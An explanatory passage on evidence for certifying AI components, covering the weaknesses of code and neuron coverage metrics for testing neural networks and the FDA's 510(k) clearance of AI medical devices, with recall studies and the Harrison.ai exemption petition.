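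Even a published standard will have to specify how much evidence is enough. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), compiled for NASA, lists the kinds of evidence a regulator should want for a trained component in an aircraft, including requirements that describe the operating environment, representative and accurate data, and proof that the component maintains its performance when moved to the aircraft's hardware. The report leaves open how much of this evidence would be enough for a component of a given criticality. DO-178C specifies the amount for hand-written software through its levels and their lists of objectives.

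## Experiments on code coverage as a test of neural networks

Structural coverage is easy to measure, so researchers have been able to run experiments to check Dmitriev and colleagues' conclusion that it does not represent what a neural network does. They have also tested several criteria meant to replace structural coverage.

### What coverage shows about hand-written code

Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that run at least once during a set of tests. If the score is 80%, a fifth of the statements never ran, and the tests provide no evidence about them. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a program whose faulty line runs only when the input is one particular number out of about four billion. Random tests would almost never include that number, but a coverage report would list the line as not run, and an engineer could then read the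 line and write a test for it.

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is stricter, and DO-178C requires it for the most critical aircraft software. A decision is a point where the program chooses what to do, and its conditions are the yes-or-no facts that the choice depends on. The tests must make each condition both true and false, and must show that each one can change the outcome by itself. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, give four tests that achieve this for a decision of the form "(A or B) and C". As a hypothetical case, let the decision be whether to open an aircraft's thrust reversers, which slow it after landing:

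| Test | A: weight on wheels | B: wheels spinning | C: lever pulled | Reversers open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes | no | no |
| 2 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | no | no | yes | no |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 already produce both outcomes and give every condition both values. But if the programmer reversed B by mistake, so that the code checks for wheels that are *not* spinning, the program would still pass tests 1 and 2 but fail tests 3 and 4. MC/DC requires a pair like 3 and 4 because they differ only in B.

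Even full MC/DC does not prove that the program is right. If the programmer misplaced the brackets and wrote "A or (B and C)", all four tests would still give the expected outcome, and they would satisfy MC/DC for the faulty program too. Yet that program would open the reversers whenever there was weight on the wheels, even if nobody had pulled the lever. Coverage is a check on the tests, mainly useful for showing when there are too few. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that it is debatable how far coverage ensures correct behaviour, but they note that a high score can raise users' confidence in a program.

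### One input, every line

A small neural network needs only four lines of code:

```
hidden  = inputs × first set of weights
hidden  = hidden, with negative values set to 0
outputs = hidden × second set of weights
answer  = position of the largest output
```

Suppose the network has two inputs, three hidden neurons (units that each compute one number from the inputs) and three outputs. With weights from an example by Sun and colleagues, the input (0, 1) gives hidden values of 1, −2 and 1. The second line of code changes the −2 to 0, the outputs are 3, −2 and 8, and the answer is the third option. This single test runs all four lines, so statement coverage is already 100% and further tests cannot raise it.

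Replacing all the weights with random numbers erases everything the network learned in training. The same input might then give hidden values of −1, 4 and −2 and outputs of −4, 12 and −16, so the answer is the second option. The same four lines of code still run, so code coverage is still 100%.

MC/DC does not help much, because the code above has no explicit decisions. Even if a programmer wrote the second line as "if the value is below zero, set it to zero", that decision would have only one condition, which the tests would have to make true once and false once. The hidden values 1, −2 and 1 do both in a single run.

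A network with random weights would soon fail the tests themselves, because its answers would be wrong. A network that answers the chosen test correctly but thousands of other inputs incorrectly is therefore more worrying. With hand-written software, a developer who stopped after one test would usually get a low coverage score and have to write more. Here, one test gives 100% coverage, so the score gives the developer no reason to continue. Safe and unsafe networks both reach 100%, so passing doesn't show whether a network is safe.

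Pei and colleagues compared code coverage with the share of neurons activated in 15 networks that processed handwritten digits, photographs, driving video, PDF files and Android apps. Their introduction says that for most of the networks, one random input reached 100% code coverage while activating less than 10% of the neurons. This is the figure people usually repeat, and the same sentence appears in a later version of *DeepXplore* in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*. However, the experiment they report in detail used ten random inputs per network. Code coverage was 100% for all 15 networks, and the share of neurons activated ranged from 0.3% to 33.1%, with nine networks at 10% or above. The two findings are compatible, since ten inputs activate more neurons than one, but only the ten-input finding comes with results for each network. The researchers also measured coverage only for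 the Python code, which relies on software libraries for most of the arithmetic, so a tool that included those libraries might give a lower figure.

The same study shows that networks with full coverage can behave badly. DeepXplore, the tool the paper is named after, takes several networks trained for the same job and an input on which they agree. It alters the input step by step until one network gives a different answer from the rest. Three of the networks steered a car from camera images, and on ordinary test images their steering was very close to a human driver's. Starting from 2,000 of those images and changing only the brightness, the tool found between 1,720 and 1,930 disagreements for each network. In one example, a network correctly steered left on the original image but steered right, into a guardrail, when the image was slightly darker.

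These numbers are not failure rates on the road, because the tool searches for inputs that make the networks disagree, and a disagreement proves only that at least one network is wrong. But ten images were enough to give each steering network a perfect code coverage score, and that score did not reveal the problem with brightness.

### Counting neurons instead of lines

Pei and colleagues proposed to count neurons instead. A neuron is active on an input if its output exceeds a threshold that the tester chooses. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test activates:

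NC(T) = |{n in N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|,

where N is the set of neurons, T the set of test inputs, out(n, x) the output of neuron n on input x, and t the threshold. (The formula as printed in the paper requires a neuron to be active on *every* input. The surrounding text makes clear that one is enough.)

In the network above, with a threshold of 0 and counting only the hidden neurons, the input (0, 1) activates two of the three neurons. The input (0, −1) reverses all the signs and activates the third, so two tests give 100% neuron coverage. With the random weights, the first input activates one neuron and the second activates the other two, again giving 100%. For this network, neuron coverage is as uninformative as code coverage and takes only one more test to satisfy.

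Larger networks are harder to cover, especially at a higher threshold, but the result then depends largely on the threshold chosen. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) ran the standard test images for a common benchmark through a network that classified only 68.7% of them correctly. Its neuron coverage was 100% at a threshold of 0 and 14% at a threshold of 0.75. A developer free to choose the threshold could therefore report either figure for a network that misclassifies nearly a third of its test images.

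Sun and colleagues adapted MC/DC itself, treating each neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. In the version closest to the original, a pair of inputs covers a pair of neurons if the earlier neuron changes sign between the two inputs, no other neuron in its layer does, and the later neuron also changes sign. The two inputs show that the earlier neuron can by itself affect the later one, much as tests 3 and 4 did for the spinning wheels. Three other versions replace one or both sign changes with a large change in value.

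This criterion is much harder to satisfy. The standard test sets that Usman and colleagues tried on five networks covered 6% to 44% of the pairs. Sun and colleagues wrote a program to search for suitable inputs, and it covered 87% to 100% of the pairs in ten networks that read handwritten digits. The search is useful for finding errors, because some of the input pairs it produced were adversarial examples, in which a network gives different answers to two inputs that look almost the same.

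A high coverage score doesn't necessarily mean that a network is good. Among the ten networks, the one with the largest share of adversarial examples (18.9% of its test pairs) had 99.7% coverage, and the one with the smallest share (5.8%) had the lowest coverage, 86.7%. An inspector who ranked them by coverage would have put the least fragile network last, though ten networks are too few to establish a trend.

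How well these replacements work matters outside research because they resemble what inspectors already use. Usman and colleagues, several of whom work at NASA's Ames Research Center, expect this resemblance to make structural criteria more likely than other measures to be adopted in certification procedures.

### Whether higher neuron coverage finds more faults

A test set with high neuron coverage should expose more faults than one with low coverage. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested this with 2,095 test sets of 100 images each. They altered ordinary images with two standard attacks, which change the pixels slightly to make a network err. To raise coverage, they added a second objective to each attack, spreading activity evenly across a layer's neurons, and they varied the weight on this objective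 to produce test sets with different levels of coverage. They counted a fault whenever an altered image led to a wrong answer.

Tests of eight networks with two attacks and four thresholds gave 64 correlations between coverage and faults found. Only 2 were strongly positive, just over half (33) were negative, and most were weak in either direction. Under the same attack and threshold, two digit-reading networks of the same general design had correlations of −0.23 (five layers) and 0.76 (ten layers). These results support the conclusion that coverage does not predict how many faults a test set will find better than they support the stronger claim in the paper's abstract that higher coverage leads to fewer defects.

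The experiment's design may also have made coverage look worse than it is. An attack with two aims has less freedom to pursue either, and the average success rate fell from 65% with no weight on coverage to 35% with the heaviest weight. This conflict between aims could explain some of the negative correlations. Harel-Canada and colleagues say they found a lack of correlation and did not study its causes, and they do not call neuron coverage useless. They warn against making it the goal when generating tests, partly because images with higher coverage also tended to look less natural.

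They also doubt the original criterion, citing research suggesting that code coverage may not correlate with finding defects in ordinary software either. If so, coverage loses less value as evidence when applied to neural networks than the standards imply. But in ordinary software, a low score still identifies specific untested lines that an engineer can read.

Researchers responded to the weaknesses of neuron coverage by designing more elaborate criteria. A leading one is Neural Coverage (NLC), which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2023. It has no threshold and measures how widely each neuron's output varies over the test set and how the neurons in a layer vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that NLC lacks the basic properties of a coverage criterion.

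The score can fall when a tester adds tests. If two inputs give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two inputs with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the test set still includes the first two. Yuan and colleagues dealt with this by counting an input only if it raises the score, but then the order of the tests matters. These four inputs give 62.5 if the 5 and −5 come first, because all four count, but 100 if the 10 and −10 come first, because the other two are then left out. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same standard test images 20 times, the lowest score for one network was 10.42% below the highest. For other networks the gap was smaller, in one case under 1%.

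NLC also has no maximum, so nobody can tell what share of the testing is complete or set a natural pass mark. Kim and colleagues accept that it could still help a program that generates tests, where the aim is only to raise the score. But if it were used as an inspection criterion, two laboratories could run identical tests on an identical network and report different scores.

Most of this work concerns networks that classify images. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) examined language models with up to 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They separated the effect of errors on coverage from the effect of new inputs, two effects that earlier studies had often mixed. Adding almost any new input to a test set may raise its coverage, so the rise that usually follows adding adversarial examples does not necessarily show that coverage responds to errors,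 although some researchers had taken it as a sign of this. Ren and colleagues therefore started with 5,000 texts that a model handled correctly and made two altered copies of each. One copy had harmless noise, such as "Htow" for "How", that left the model's answer unchanged. The other had a similar change, such as "medicwne" for "medicine", that made the answer wrong.

Both kinds of copy raised coverage by nearly the same amount. On BERT-type models, for example, noisy copies raised one criterion by 0.193 and copies that caused errors raised it by 0.198. Over all criteria and models, the copies that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than the noisy ones, according to the abstract and the summary of findings (the running text has 0.28%). Many of the differences were statistically significant, so coverage probably does respond slightly to errors. But the response is far too small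 for an inspector to use, because coverage would rise by almost the same amount whether the new tests had exposed errors or only contained typing mistakes.

### The case for coverage as a measure of variety

Coverage still has defenders, and their best argument is that it measures how varied a set of tests is. Pei and colleagues ran their tool on digit images with and without setting it to raise neuron coverage. With that setting, it found fewer disagreements between networks in all three runs (776 instead of 871 in one), but the altered images were more varied. The researchers consider this a good tradeoff because a tool can produce hundreds of nearly identical failures with one cause. They also found that two images of different digits shared fewer active neurons (about 46) than two images of the same digit (about 74). Tests that activate many different neurons are therefore likely to include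 different kinds of input.

Ren and colleagues found similar support in language models. They compared a set of 5,000 varied texts with sets made of many slightly altered copies of a small sample, and the coverage scores ranked the sets as expected in 26 of 33 configurations. They also compared texts from one category with an equal number from two categories, and the scores ranked these as expected in 30 of 33. They suggest that coverage could help a team with a limited budget choose which examples to label.

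The 26 successes depend on an assumption that Kim and colleagues dispute. Ren and colleagues took the design of that comparison from Yuan and colleagues, who assumed that altered copies of a few inputs must be less varied than the original set. Kim and colleagues showed that whether that is true depends on the choice of inputs and the measure of variety. On a standard set of small photographs, copies of 100 well-chosen images kept most of the variety of the full 10,000, measured by the network's activity. The result for categories rests on a safer assumption, because few people would deny that texts from two categories are more varied than texts from one.

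Coverage can also guide a search for errors, though some coverage criteria do this better than others. Ren and colleagues generated 10,000 altered texts at random, and 1,589 of them caused errors. When they kept building on the texts that raised neuron coverage, the number was 1,604, hardly an improvement. Combining three coverage criteria raised it to 2,045. That is a gain of 4.56 percentage points over random generation, as the abstract states. The introduction gives 3.35, which the results do not support. The researchers call the gain slight, but it amounts to 29% more errors for a few minutes of extra computing, and a developer might reasonably want that.

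These results suggest that neuron coverage could be of modest use to an inspector. A low score could be a warning that the test images are too alike, for instance because they come from the same few airports. A high score is weaker evidence, because neuron coverage can register only the features that the network responds to. If the training images included no wheelchair users, the network may have no neurons that respond specifically to wheelchairs, and a test set without wheelchair users could still activate every neuron. None of these studies tested that case, but it follows from the definition of neuron coverage.

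### From research networks to certified products

None of the networks in these experiments was part of a certified product. Many were small networks for reading digits or sorting photographs, which researchers use because they are public and quick to run. The finding about statement coverage should also apply to larger networks, because it depends on how people write the code and not on the network's size or purpose. The correlations between neuron coverage and faults are less certain to apply, because they varied so much even between similar networks.

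The experiments also defined faults narrowly. Kim and colleagues point out that studies of coverage have looked almost entirely at adversarial examples and given little or no attention to ordinary inputs that a network gets wrong. A car's pedestrian detector is more likely to encounter snow or an unusual coat than an image altered pixel by pixel. Coverage might be better or worse at finding such ordinary faults, and these experiments give little basis for guessing which.

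Researchers could test coverage criteria more directly on networks with known defects, which software tools can now produce by imitating common mistakes in building and training. Kim and colleagues made 101 such networks for a related purpose and found that the standard test images exposed 44 of them, though some of the other defects may have been too mild to matter. They recommend judging coverage criteria on networks of this kind. If researchers set a pass mark and counted how many sound and defective networks reached it, they could estimate how much evidence a pass gives that a network is sound.

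None of the studies observed a company or an inspector, so they cannot show that anybody has approved a product because of a meaningless coverage score. In aviation, coverage is one objective among many, and a network that met it could still fail the tests based on its requirements. A certified product would also contain a good deal of hand-written code around the network, such as the safety monitor in the Runway Sign Classifier, and coverage is as meaningful for that code as it ever was. The risk comes from combining the two kinds of code in one figure. If a product has 9,800 lines of ordinary code and 200 lines that run a network, a report of 100% coverage gives useful evidence about the tests of the ordinary code but almost none about the tests of the network, even if the network makes all the decisions that could hurt someone. An inspector can avoid this problem by asking for separate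 figures and for a different kind of evidence about the network.

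## Approval records of AI medical devices cleared by comparison with older ones

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell medical devices, and it publishes a list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) counts 1,614 authorisations on the list from September 1995 to June 2026, including 335 in 2025. About 96% of them came through a route called 510(k), after a section of US law. The company shows that its product is like one already on the market, and the FDA then "clears" it for sale. An improved version that a company resubmits gets a second entry, so Alshahrani estimates that the list covers 1,195 distinct devices.

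### Steps of a 510(k) comparison

US law sorts medical devices into three classes. For most devices in class III, the riskiest, a company needs premarket approval and must show that the device is safe and effective in its own right. Class I devices only have to meet general rules. Nearly all AI devices are in class II, where the FDA can add "special controls", such as a performance standard, for a type of device. Makers of most class II devices must also send the FDA a premarket notification, called a 510(k). According to a notice in the Federal Register (2025), they may not sell the device until the FDA finds it "substantially equivalent" to a legally marketed device that does not itself need premarket approval. The company proposes this older device, which is called the predicate.

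A hypothetical new program uses a neural network, trained on labelled scans, to mark possible tumours on lung scans. Its predicate, the older program it is compared with, uses hand-written rules to mark any bright, round spot above a certain size. The reviewer first compares the intended uses, which match because both programs mark spots for a radiologist to look at. If they did not match, the comparison would end there. The reviewer then compares the technology, which differs. The difference is acceptable if it does not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and if performance data show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The company might run both programs on 300 scans and report that the new one found 90% of the tumours and the old one 85%.

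The FDA (2025) confirmed in draft guidance that a device with AI can be substantially equivalent to one without it if both have the same intended use and the AI device "does not introduce different questions of safety and effectiveness", among other requirements.

A lot depends on how broadly the reviewer words those questions. A reviewer can ask how many tumours either program misses, but whether it misses more on scanners absent from its training data is a question that makes sense only for the network. The same draft guidance lists several concerns of this narrower kind, including that AI devices can be sensitive to distribution shift and may rely on correlations with no plausible biological basis. The FDA has cleared many AI devices with non-AI predicates, so it evidently has not taken the stricter view, which these concerns could support, that a trained component almost always raises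 different questions.

If a clearance is sound, it establishes that the new device does about as well as the predicate for the same purpose, on the evidence submitted. It does not establish that the predicate was any good, that the new device will do as well in a hospital unlike those that supplied the test scans, or that patients will be healthier because doctors use it. Congress did not design the comparison to settle these matters. (Whether doctors and patients know this is a separate question.)

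For much hardware, comparison with an older device is informative. A new syringe with the same shape and materials as an old one will probably fail in the same ways, so years of experience with the old one count as evidence about the new one. The 510(k) route relies on this assumption. A neural network that replaces hand-written rules serves the same purpose, but there is no reason to expect it to make the same mistakes.

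### Predicates and their predicates

Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023), in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, traced the predicates of AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2019 and 2021 back through successive generations. More than a third of the devices came from non-AI devices in the first generation. In radiology especially, the AI's task often changed along the chain of predicates, which the researchers considered a safety concern.

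More recent data look similar. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) examined 168 devices from 2024. The 510(k) devices among them relied on 141 different primary predicates, of which 50 (35%) were not AI devices. That share may be somewhat too high, because the researchers counted any predicate missing from the FDA's list of AI devices as non-AI, and the FDA acknowledges that the list is incomplete.

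Some devices differ substantially from their predicates. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices*, a 2026 survey of products for intensive care, covers 24 devices with 510(k) clearance. Most differed from their predicates in fairly small ways, such as a different patient group or an improved algorithm. But BriefCase, Lung AI and a version of Critical Care Suite that checks the position of breathing tubes had predicates intended for other conditions, body parts or types of image.

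Such devices can pass the first step if the reviewer describes the intended use broadly enough, for instance as "alerting a radiologist to an urgent finding". That might be reasonable for ordinary alarm software, because much of the code is the same whatever the alarm is for. But a network has to learn each disease from examples of that disease, so one network's success in detecting bleeding in the brain is almost no evidence of how well another detects a collapsed lung. In these cases the predicate provides very little evidence, and reviewers have to rely almost entirely on the performance data.

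A long chain of comparisons can also hide a gradual decline. Suppose reviewers accept a new device if its tumour detection rate is no more than two percentage points below its predicate's. The rate could fall from 90% to 80% over five generations, even though each device passed its comparison. Almarie and colleagues found that the median predicate had been on the market for 2.2 years, so five generations might take about eleven years. This decline is only a possibility, since the law sets no such margin and companies usually try to improve on older products. Reviewers could guard against it by also comparing each device with a fixed standard.

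Outsiders can seldom check the performance data. Almarie and colleagues found that only 49 of the 168 public summaries gave both sensitivity (the share of sick patients a device detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly identifies as healthy). Only 26 reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the test data. FDA reviewers see more than the public does, so a summary that lacks these details does not prove that the review was inadequate.

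### How many devices companies have tested on patients

In August 2026, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues published a much-repeated count, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. For all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025, they collected the trial registrations mentioned on the agency's summary pages and searched for publications. They linked 34 devices (2.5%) to registered prospective trials, in which researchers enrol patients and follow them forward in time. Twelve had posted results. Only three had a trial whose main measure was an outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to carry on daily life. Most of the other trials measured accuracy or a similar substitute for such outcomes. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices and three of the trials.

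The count of prospective trials may be slightly high, because the paper's breakdown lists four of the 34 as retrospective, meaning they used past patients' records. But the method would miss a trial that the company left out of its FDA summary and that the search for publications did not find. The 1,357 also include products for which nobody would run a trial with deaths as the outcome. About a quarter of the authorisations in Alshahrani's count are for imaging systems, such as scanners with built-in AI. If the AI only removes noise from an image, a test of image quality may be enough.

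A device that has not been tested on patient outcomes may still have been tested in other ways. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a reported clinical performance study for 505 of 903 devices (56%). A company can test its software on hundreds of stored scans with known diagnoses and still have no trial on Abulibdeh and colleagues' list. Abulibdeh and colleagues accept that a lack of published evidence does not necessarily mean the FDA is failing in its oversight.

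Their finding still shows that one criterion is missing, the device's effect on patient care. Accuracy is nearly all a buyer needs to know about a thermometer, because doctors have long known what to do with a temperature. The benefit of a program that marks suspicious spots on scans depends on how doctors respond to the marks. They may catch cancers earlier, or they may order biopsies of harmless spots and look less carefully at the unmarked parts of the scan. Testing the program's accuracy on stored scans cannot show which of these happens, and the 510(k) route does not generally require a trial that could.

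### Two counts of recalls

If the comparison lets unsafe devices through, some of them should later be recalled. In the United States, a recall can be a correction, such as a software patch or a new warning, so the product can stay on the market. Two studies have counted recalls of AI devices and compared them with the evidence companies reported before clearance.

| | Lee, Kramer and colleagues, in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) | Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) |
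|---|---|---|
| AI devices studied | 950 | 903 |
| Recalls counted up to | November 2024 | 31 August 2024 |
| Devices with a recall | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Link between absent evidence and recalls | Odds ratio 2.8 for devices with no reported validation | Hazard ratio 1.39 for devices with missing study information |
| 95% interval | 1.6 to 4.7 | 0.84 to 3.52 |

The three extra months can explain only a handful of the 17 additional devices in the older study, because recalls are rare. Differences in method probably matter more. Lee and colleagues matched each device to entries in the FDA's recall database. Ren, Zheng and colleagues took their recall data from an earlier study and wrote of devices "formally withdrawn from the market", which suggests a narrower definition, though they do not explain the difference. Lee and colleagues also report 182 recalls. This figure counts every pairing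 of a recall with a device, so one fault that affects five products counts five times.

All these shares will grow, because many of the devices were new when the researchers counted recalls. After allowing for this, Lee and colleagues estimated that 8.2% of devices are recalled within five years. They also found that 43% of the recalls came in the first year after clearance, about double the figure for all 510(k) devices. They suggested that the review may overlook early failures, but a group with many new devices will show a large share of early recalls even if its devices fail no earlier than others, because a device cleared in 2023 could not have had a fifth-year recall by 2024.

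An odds ratio of 2.8 means that if companies recalled 4% of the devices with reported validation, they would recall about 10% of otherwise similar devices without it. The raw numbers in the newer study show a similar gap. Companies recalled 13 of the 505 devices that had a clinical performance study (2.6%), 17 of the 218 that had none (7.8%), and 13 of the 180 for which the information was missing (7.2%).

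The gap shrank once Ren, Zheng and colleagues adjusted for other differences between devices. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of recalls over time, was 1.39, with an interval running from slightly fewer recalls to more than three times as many. They still counted this as an increased risk because they required only an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1.

One likely reason for the smaller effect is that their model adjusted for whether a device included hardware. Lee and colleagues adjusted for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty, but not for hardware. A manufacturer may add an AI feature to a scanner, get it cleared with engineering tests but no clinical study, and later recall the scanner over a faulty part. The lack of a study and the recall would then occur together even though neither caused the other.

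The newer model may also have adjusted too much. It is designed to shrink weak effects towards zero, and it adjusts for problems reported after a device went on sale. If poor testing leads to more problems and those problems lead to recalls, holding the number of problems constant removes part of the effect of poor testing. The true link between testing and recalls could therefore lie between the two published figures. If that link is real, clinical studies still help to separate better devices from worse ones, but companies can often skip them.

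Neither study compares AI devices with non-AI devices that do the same job, so they cannot show whether the old route works worse for AI than for the products Congress had in mind. The recalls also may not concern the AI, since Muehlematter and colleagues found only a few that might have affected an AI component.

### Why standalone software has so few recalls

The largest difference in the newer study was between software-only devices and those that combined software with hardware, a distinction that has little to do with clinical evidence. Companies recalled 14 of the 664 software-only devices (2.1%) and 29 of the 239 combined devices (12.1%). After adjustment, the combined devices still had about 4.5 times the recall rate of the software-only ones.

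The simplest explanation is that standalone software is safer because it has no battery to overheat or arm to come loose. A scanner with AI can fail in every way that a scanner without AI can. On this view, the 2.1% reflects well on the 510(k) route, since it suggests that the FDA is clearing AI software that mostly works.

Software failures may also be harder to see than physical ones such as a cracked casing. A program that misses a tumour returns an unmarked scan, just as it does for a healthy patient. If the tumour is found a year later, the doctors may conclude that it grew quickly or that the radiologist should have caught it. A company that discovers the fault can correct it with a routine update, and Lee and colleagues note that their count leaves out updates that companies did not label as recalls. A gradual decline in performance is even less likely to appear in the records. *AEGIS*,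 an October 2026 proposal for monitoring medical AI, points out that nobody has to report such a decline to the FDA's database of harm and malfunctions.

Recall records alone don't show whether software devices have fewer defects than hardware devices or whether fewer of their defects lead to recalls. A recall appears in the records only if a device has a defect, somebody notices it, and the company calls the remedy a recall. If 12% of devices in both groups had a serious defect, and every hardware defect but only about one in six software defects led to a recall, the recall rates would be roughly the 12% and 2% that the researchers found. The rates would be the same if the software had a sixth as many defects and companies recalled every defective product.

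A program that few hospitals use has few chances to fail. Harrison.ai, which sells radiology AI, estimates that AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States. Lee and colleagues found that publicly traded companies made 53% of the AI devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. They suspect pressure from investors to launch quickly, but large companies probably also have more devices in use and more staff to follow up complaints.

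Hardware faults very likely explain a good part of the gap, since combined devices have more parts that can break, but 2.1% still does not measure how safe the software is. One way to measure that would be to run a random sample of cleared programs on new scans with confirmed diagnoses, taken from hospitals that played no part in the programs' development, and count how many programs perform well below the results in their submissions. None of the registry studies did this.

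### The Harrison.ai petition

In October 2025 Harrison.ai asked the FDA to drop the 510(k) premarket notification requirement for many of its own and its competitors' products. US law lets the agency exempt a type of class II device if notification is not necessary to assure safety and effectiveness. The petition covered four types of radiology software: computer-aided detection, which finds abnormalities; computer-aided diagnosis, which helps to diagnose them; software that does both; and triage software, which moves urgent cases to the front of the queue.

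Under the proposal, a company that had obtained one clearance could sell further products without a new 510(k). The earlier clearance had to be for triage software if the new product was triage software, while for the other three types a clearance for any of the three would be enough. The company would have to monitor its products after sale, publish information about them and train users, and all existing special controls would stay in force. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that most of the more than 45 public comments opposed the idea. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) objected that, besides making small changes to old products, companies could bring entirely new ones into clinics without review, including products with a new architecture or new sources of data.

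The FDA judges such requests by factors it set out in 1998. One is whether users would readily detect changes that could affect safety, "by visual examination or other means such as routine testing", before they cause harm. A change that does not materially increase the risk is also acceptable. Relying on users to notice changes suits many simple devices, such as bandages, because a nurse can see when one no longer sticks. The petition argued that it also suits radiology AI, because a licensed radiologist looks at the same images as the software.

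The FDA rejected that argument when it refused the petition in a letter of 1 April 2026. As Carey reports, the agency replied that a patient's true condition may be unknown until after the software has contributed to a wrong diagnosis. In breast screening, for example, a radiologist can see both the image and the software's mark on it, but often cannot tell whether the mark is correct without a biopsy.

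The old criterion worked in this case because it included the condition about visible changes. The FDA could therefore check whether that condition held for AI, and found that it did not. The code reused on Ariane 501 contained no such reminder of the conditions it depended on.

The FDA also said that an earlier clearance "may not reflect that a manufacturer is proficient in" the AI development processes behind even the cleared device, let alone those that a future device would need. Detecting a different disease, for example, may require different data, different experts and a different way of establishing the right answer.

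In support, the FDA cited its experience with one category of detection or diagnosis software. Over several years, it had put every submission it eventually cleared in that category on hold to ask for more information. According to Carey, the reasons in each case included problems with the methods or results of performance testing, even though many of the companies already had clearance for similar software. *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, Harrison.ai's reply, gives performance testing as the reason in most cases rather than all.

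Harrison.ai draws the opposite conclusion from the same figure, arguing that if experienced companies all fail to satisfy the FDA at the first attempt, the requirements themselves should be examined. It calls the evidence the FDA requires "structurally mismatched with how the technology works". Its main example is software that checks an X-ray for more than 100 findings at once, much as a radiologist does. The company says that doctors outside the US already use such tools, whereas its nine US clearances cover 13 conditions on chest X-rays and brain scans.

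A simple calculation gives this argument some support. Suppose a program checks for 100 conditions and gives a false alarm for 1% of healthy patients on each one. Each of the 100 functions looks excellent when tested alone, but if the errors are independent, about 63% of healthy patients will get at least one false alarm. Rules written for software with a single task would not reveal this problem, so a program with 100 tasks does need a different kind of test. The calculation is also a reason not to let companies add new findings without review.

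Harrison.ai endorses several changes that appeared in the public comments. It wants to reduce the need for studies in which a group of radiologists read the same cases with and without the software. These studies are slow and expensive, and the company would rely more on tests of the software alone because, it says, doctors routinely verify the output. It also wants the FDA to accept more foreign data and to count time saved by doctors as a benefit. The proposal on foreign data seems the easiest to accept, provided that the patients and scanners resemble those in the United States. The case for fewer reader studies is weaker because it assumes that doctors will catch the software's mistakes, and a reader study is one of the few ways to find out whether they do.

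The figure about holds cannot settle the dispute, because if the FDA puts every submission on hold, a hold doesn't show which products are worse. The value of the review depends on what companies did between the hold and the clearance. It protected patients if companies repeated their tests properly and found faults, but mostly caused delay if they only rewrote documents. Harrison.ai also points out that the FDA does not systematically record when a company removes functions from a product in response to its comments. Such a record would help to show what the holds achieve.

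The FDA has since begun to consider other kinds of evidence for some products. According to AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices*, the agency published a 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, in which it proposed evaluating devices through a "competency assessment" that combines benchmark tests with clinical confirmation. The paper is not a rule, and comments on it closed in October.

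### Plans for changing a cleared product

The 510(k) route is also based on the assumption that the product stays the same after clearance. If a company changes a device in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it generally has to submit a new 510(k). This is seldom a burden for a scalpel, but developers can often improve a machine-learning component by training it on new data. A company that has to go through a new review each time may prefer to leave an outdated version in use. Most companies "lock" their models, keeping the values from training fixed while the device is in use.

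In its letter, the FDA suggested a predetermined change control plan as another way to achieve some of what Harrison.ai wanted. Congress authorised these plans in 2022. A company describes future changes in its original submission and, if the FDA accepts the plan, can make them later without a new submission. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* (2026) lists the three parts that the FDA expects under its current guidance: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. A plan does not allow a device to keep learning by itself or to take on a new intended use.

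The makers of Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, retrained it under a plan that the FDA had accepted with the original device. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (2026) reports that the new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. It also had to do no worse than the old version in subgroups of patients, and no patient could appear in both the training data and the test data. For the retrained model, fixed targets are a better criterion than similarity to a predicate because they would expose a gradual decline.

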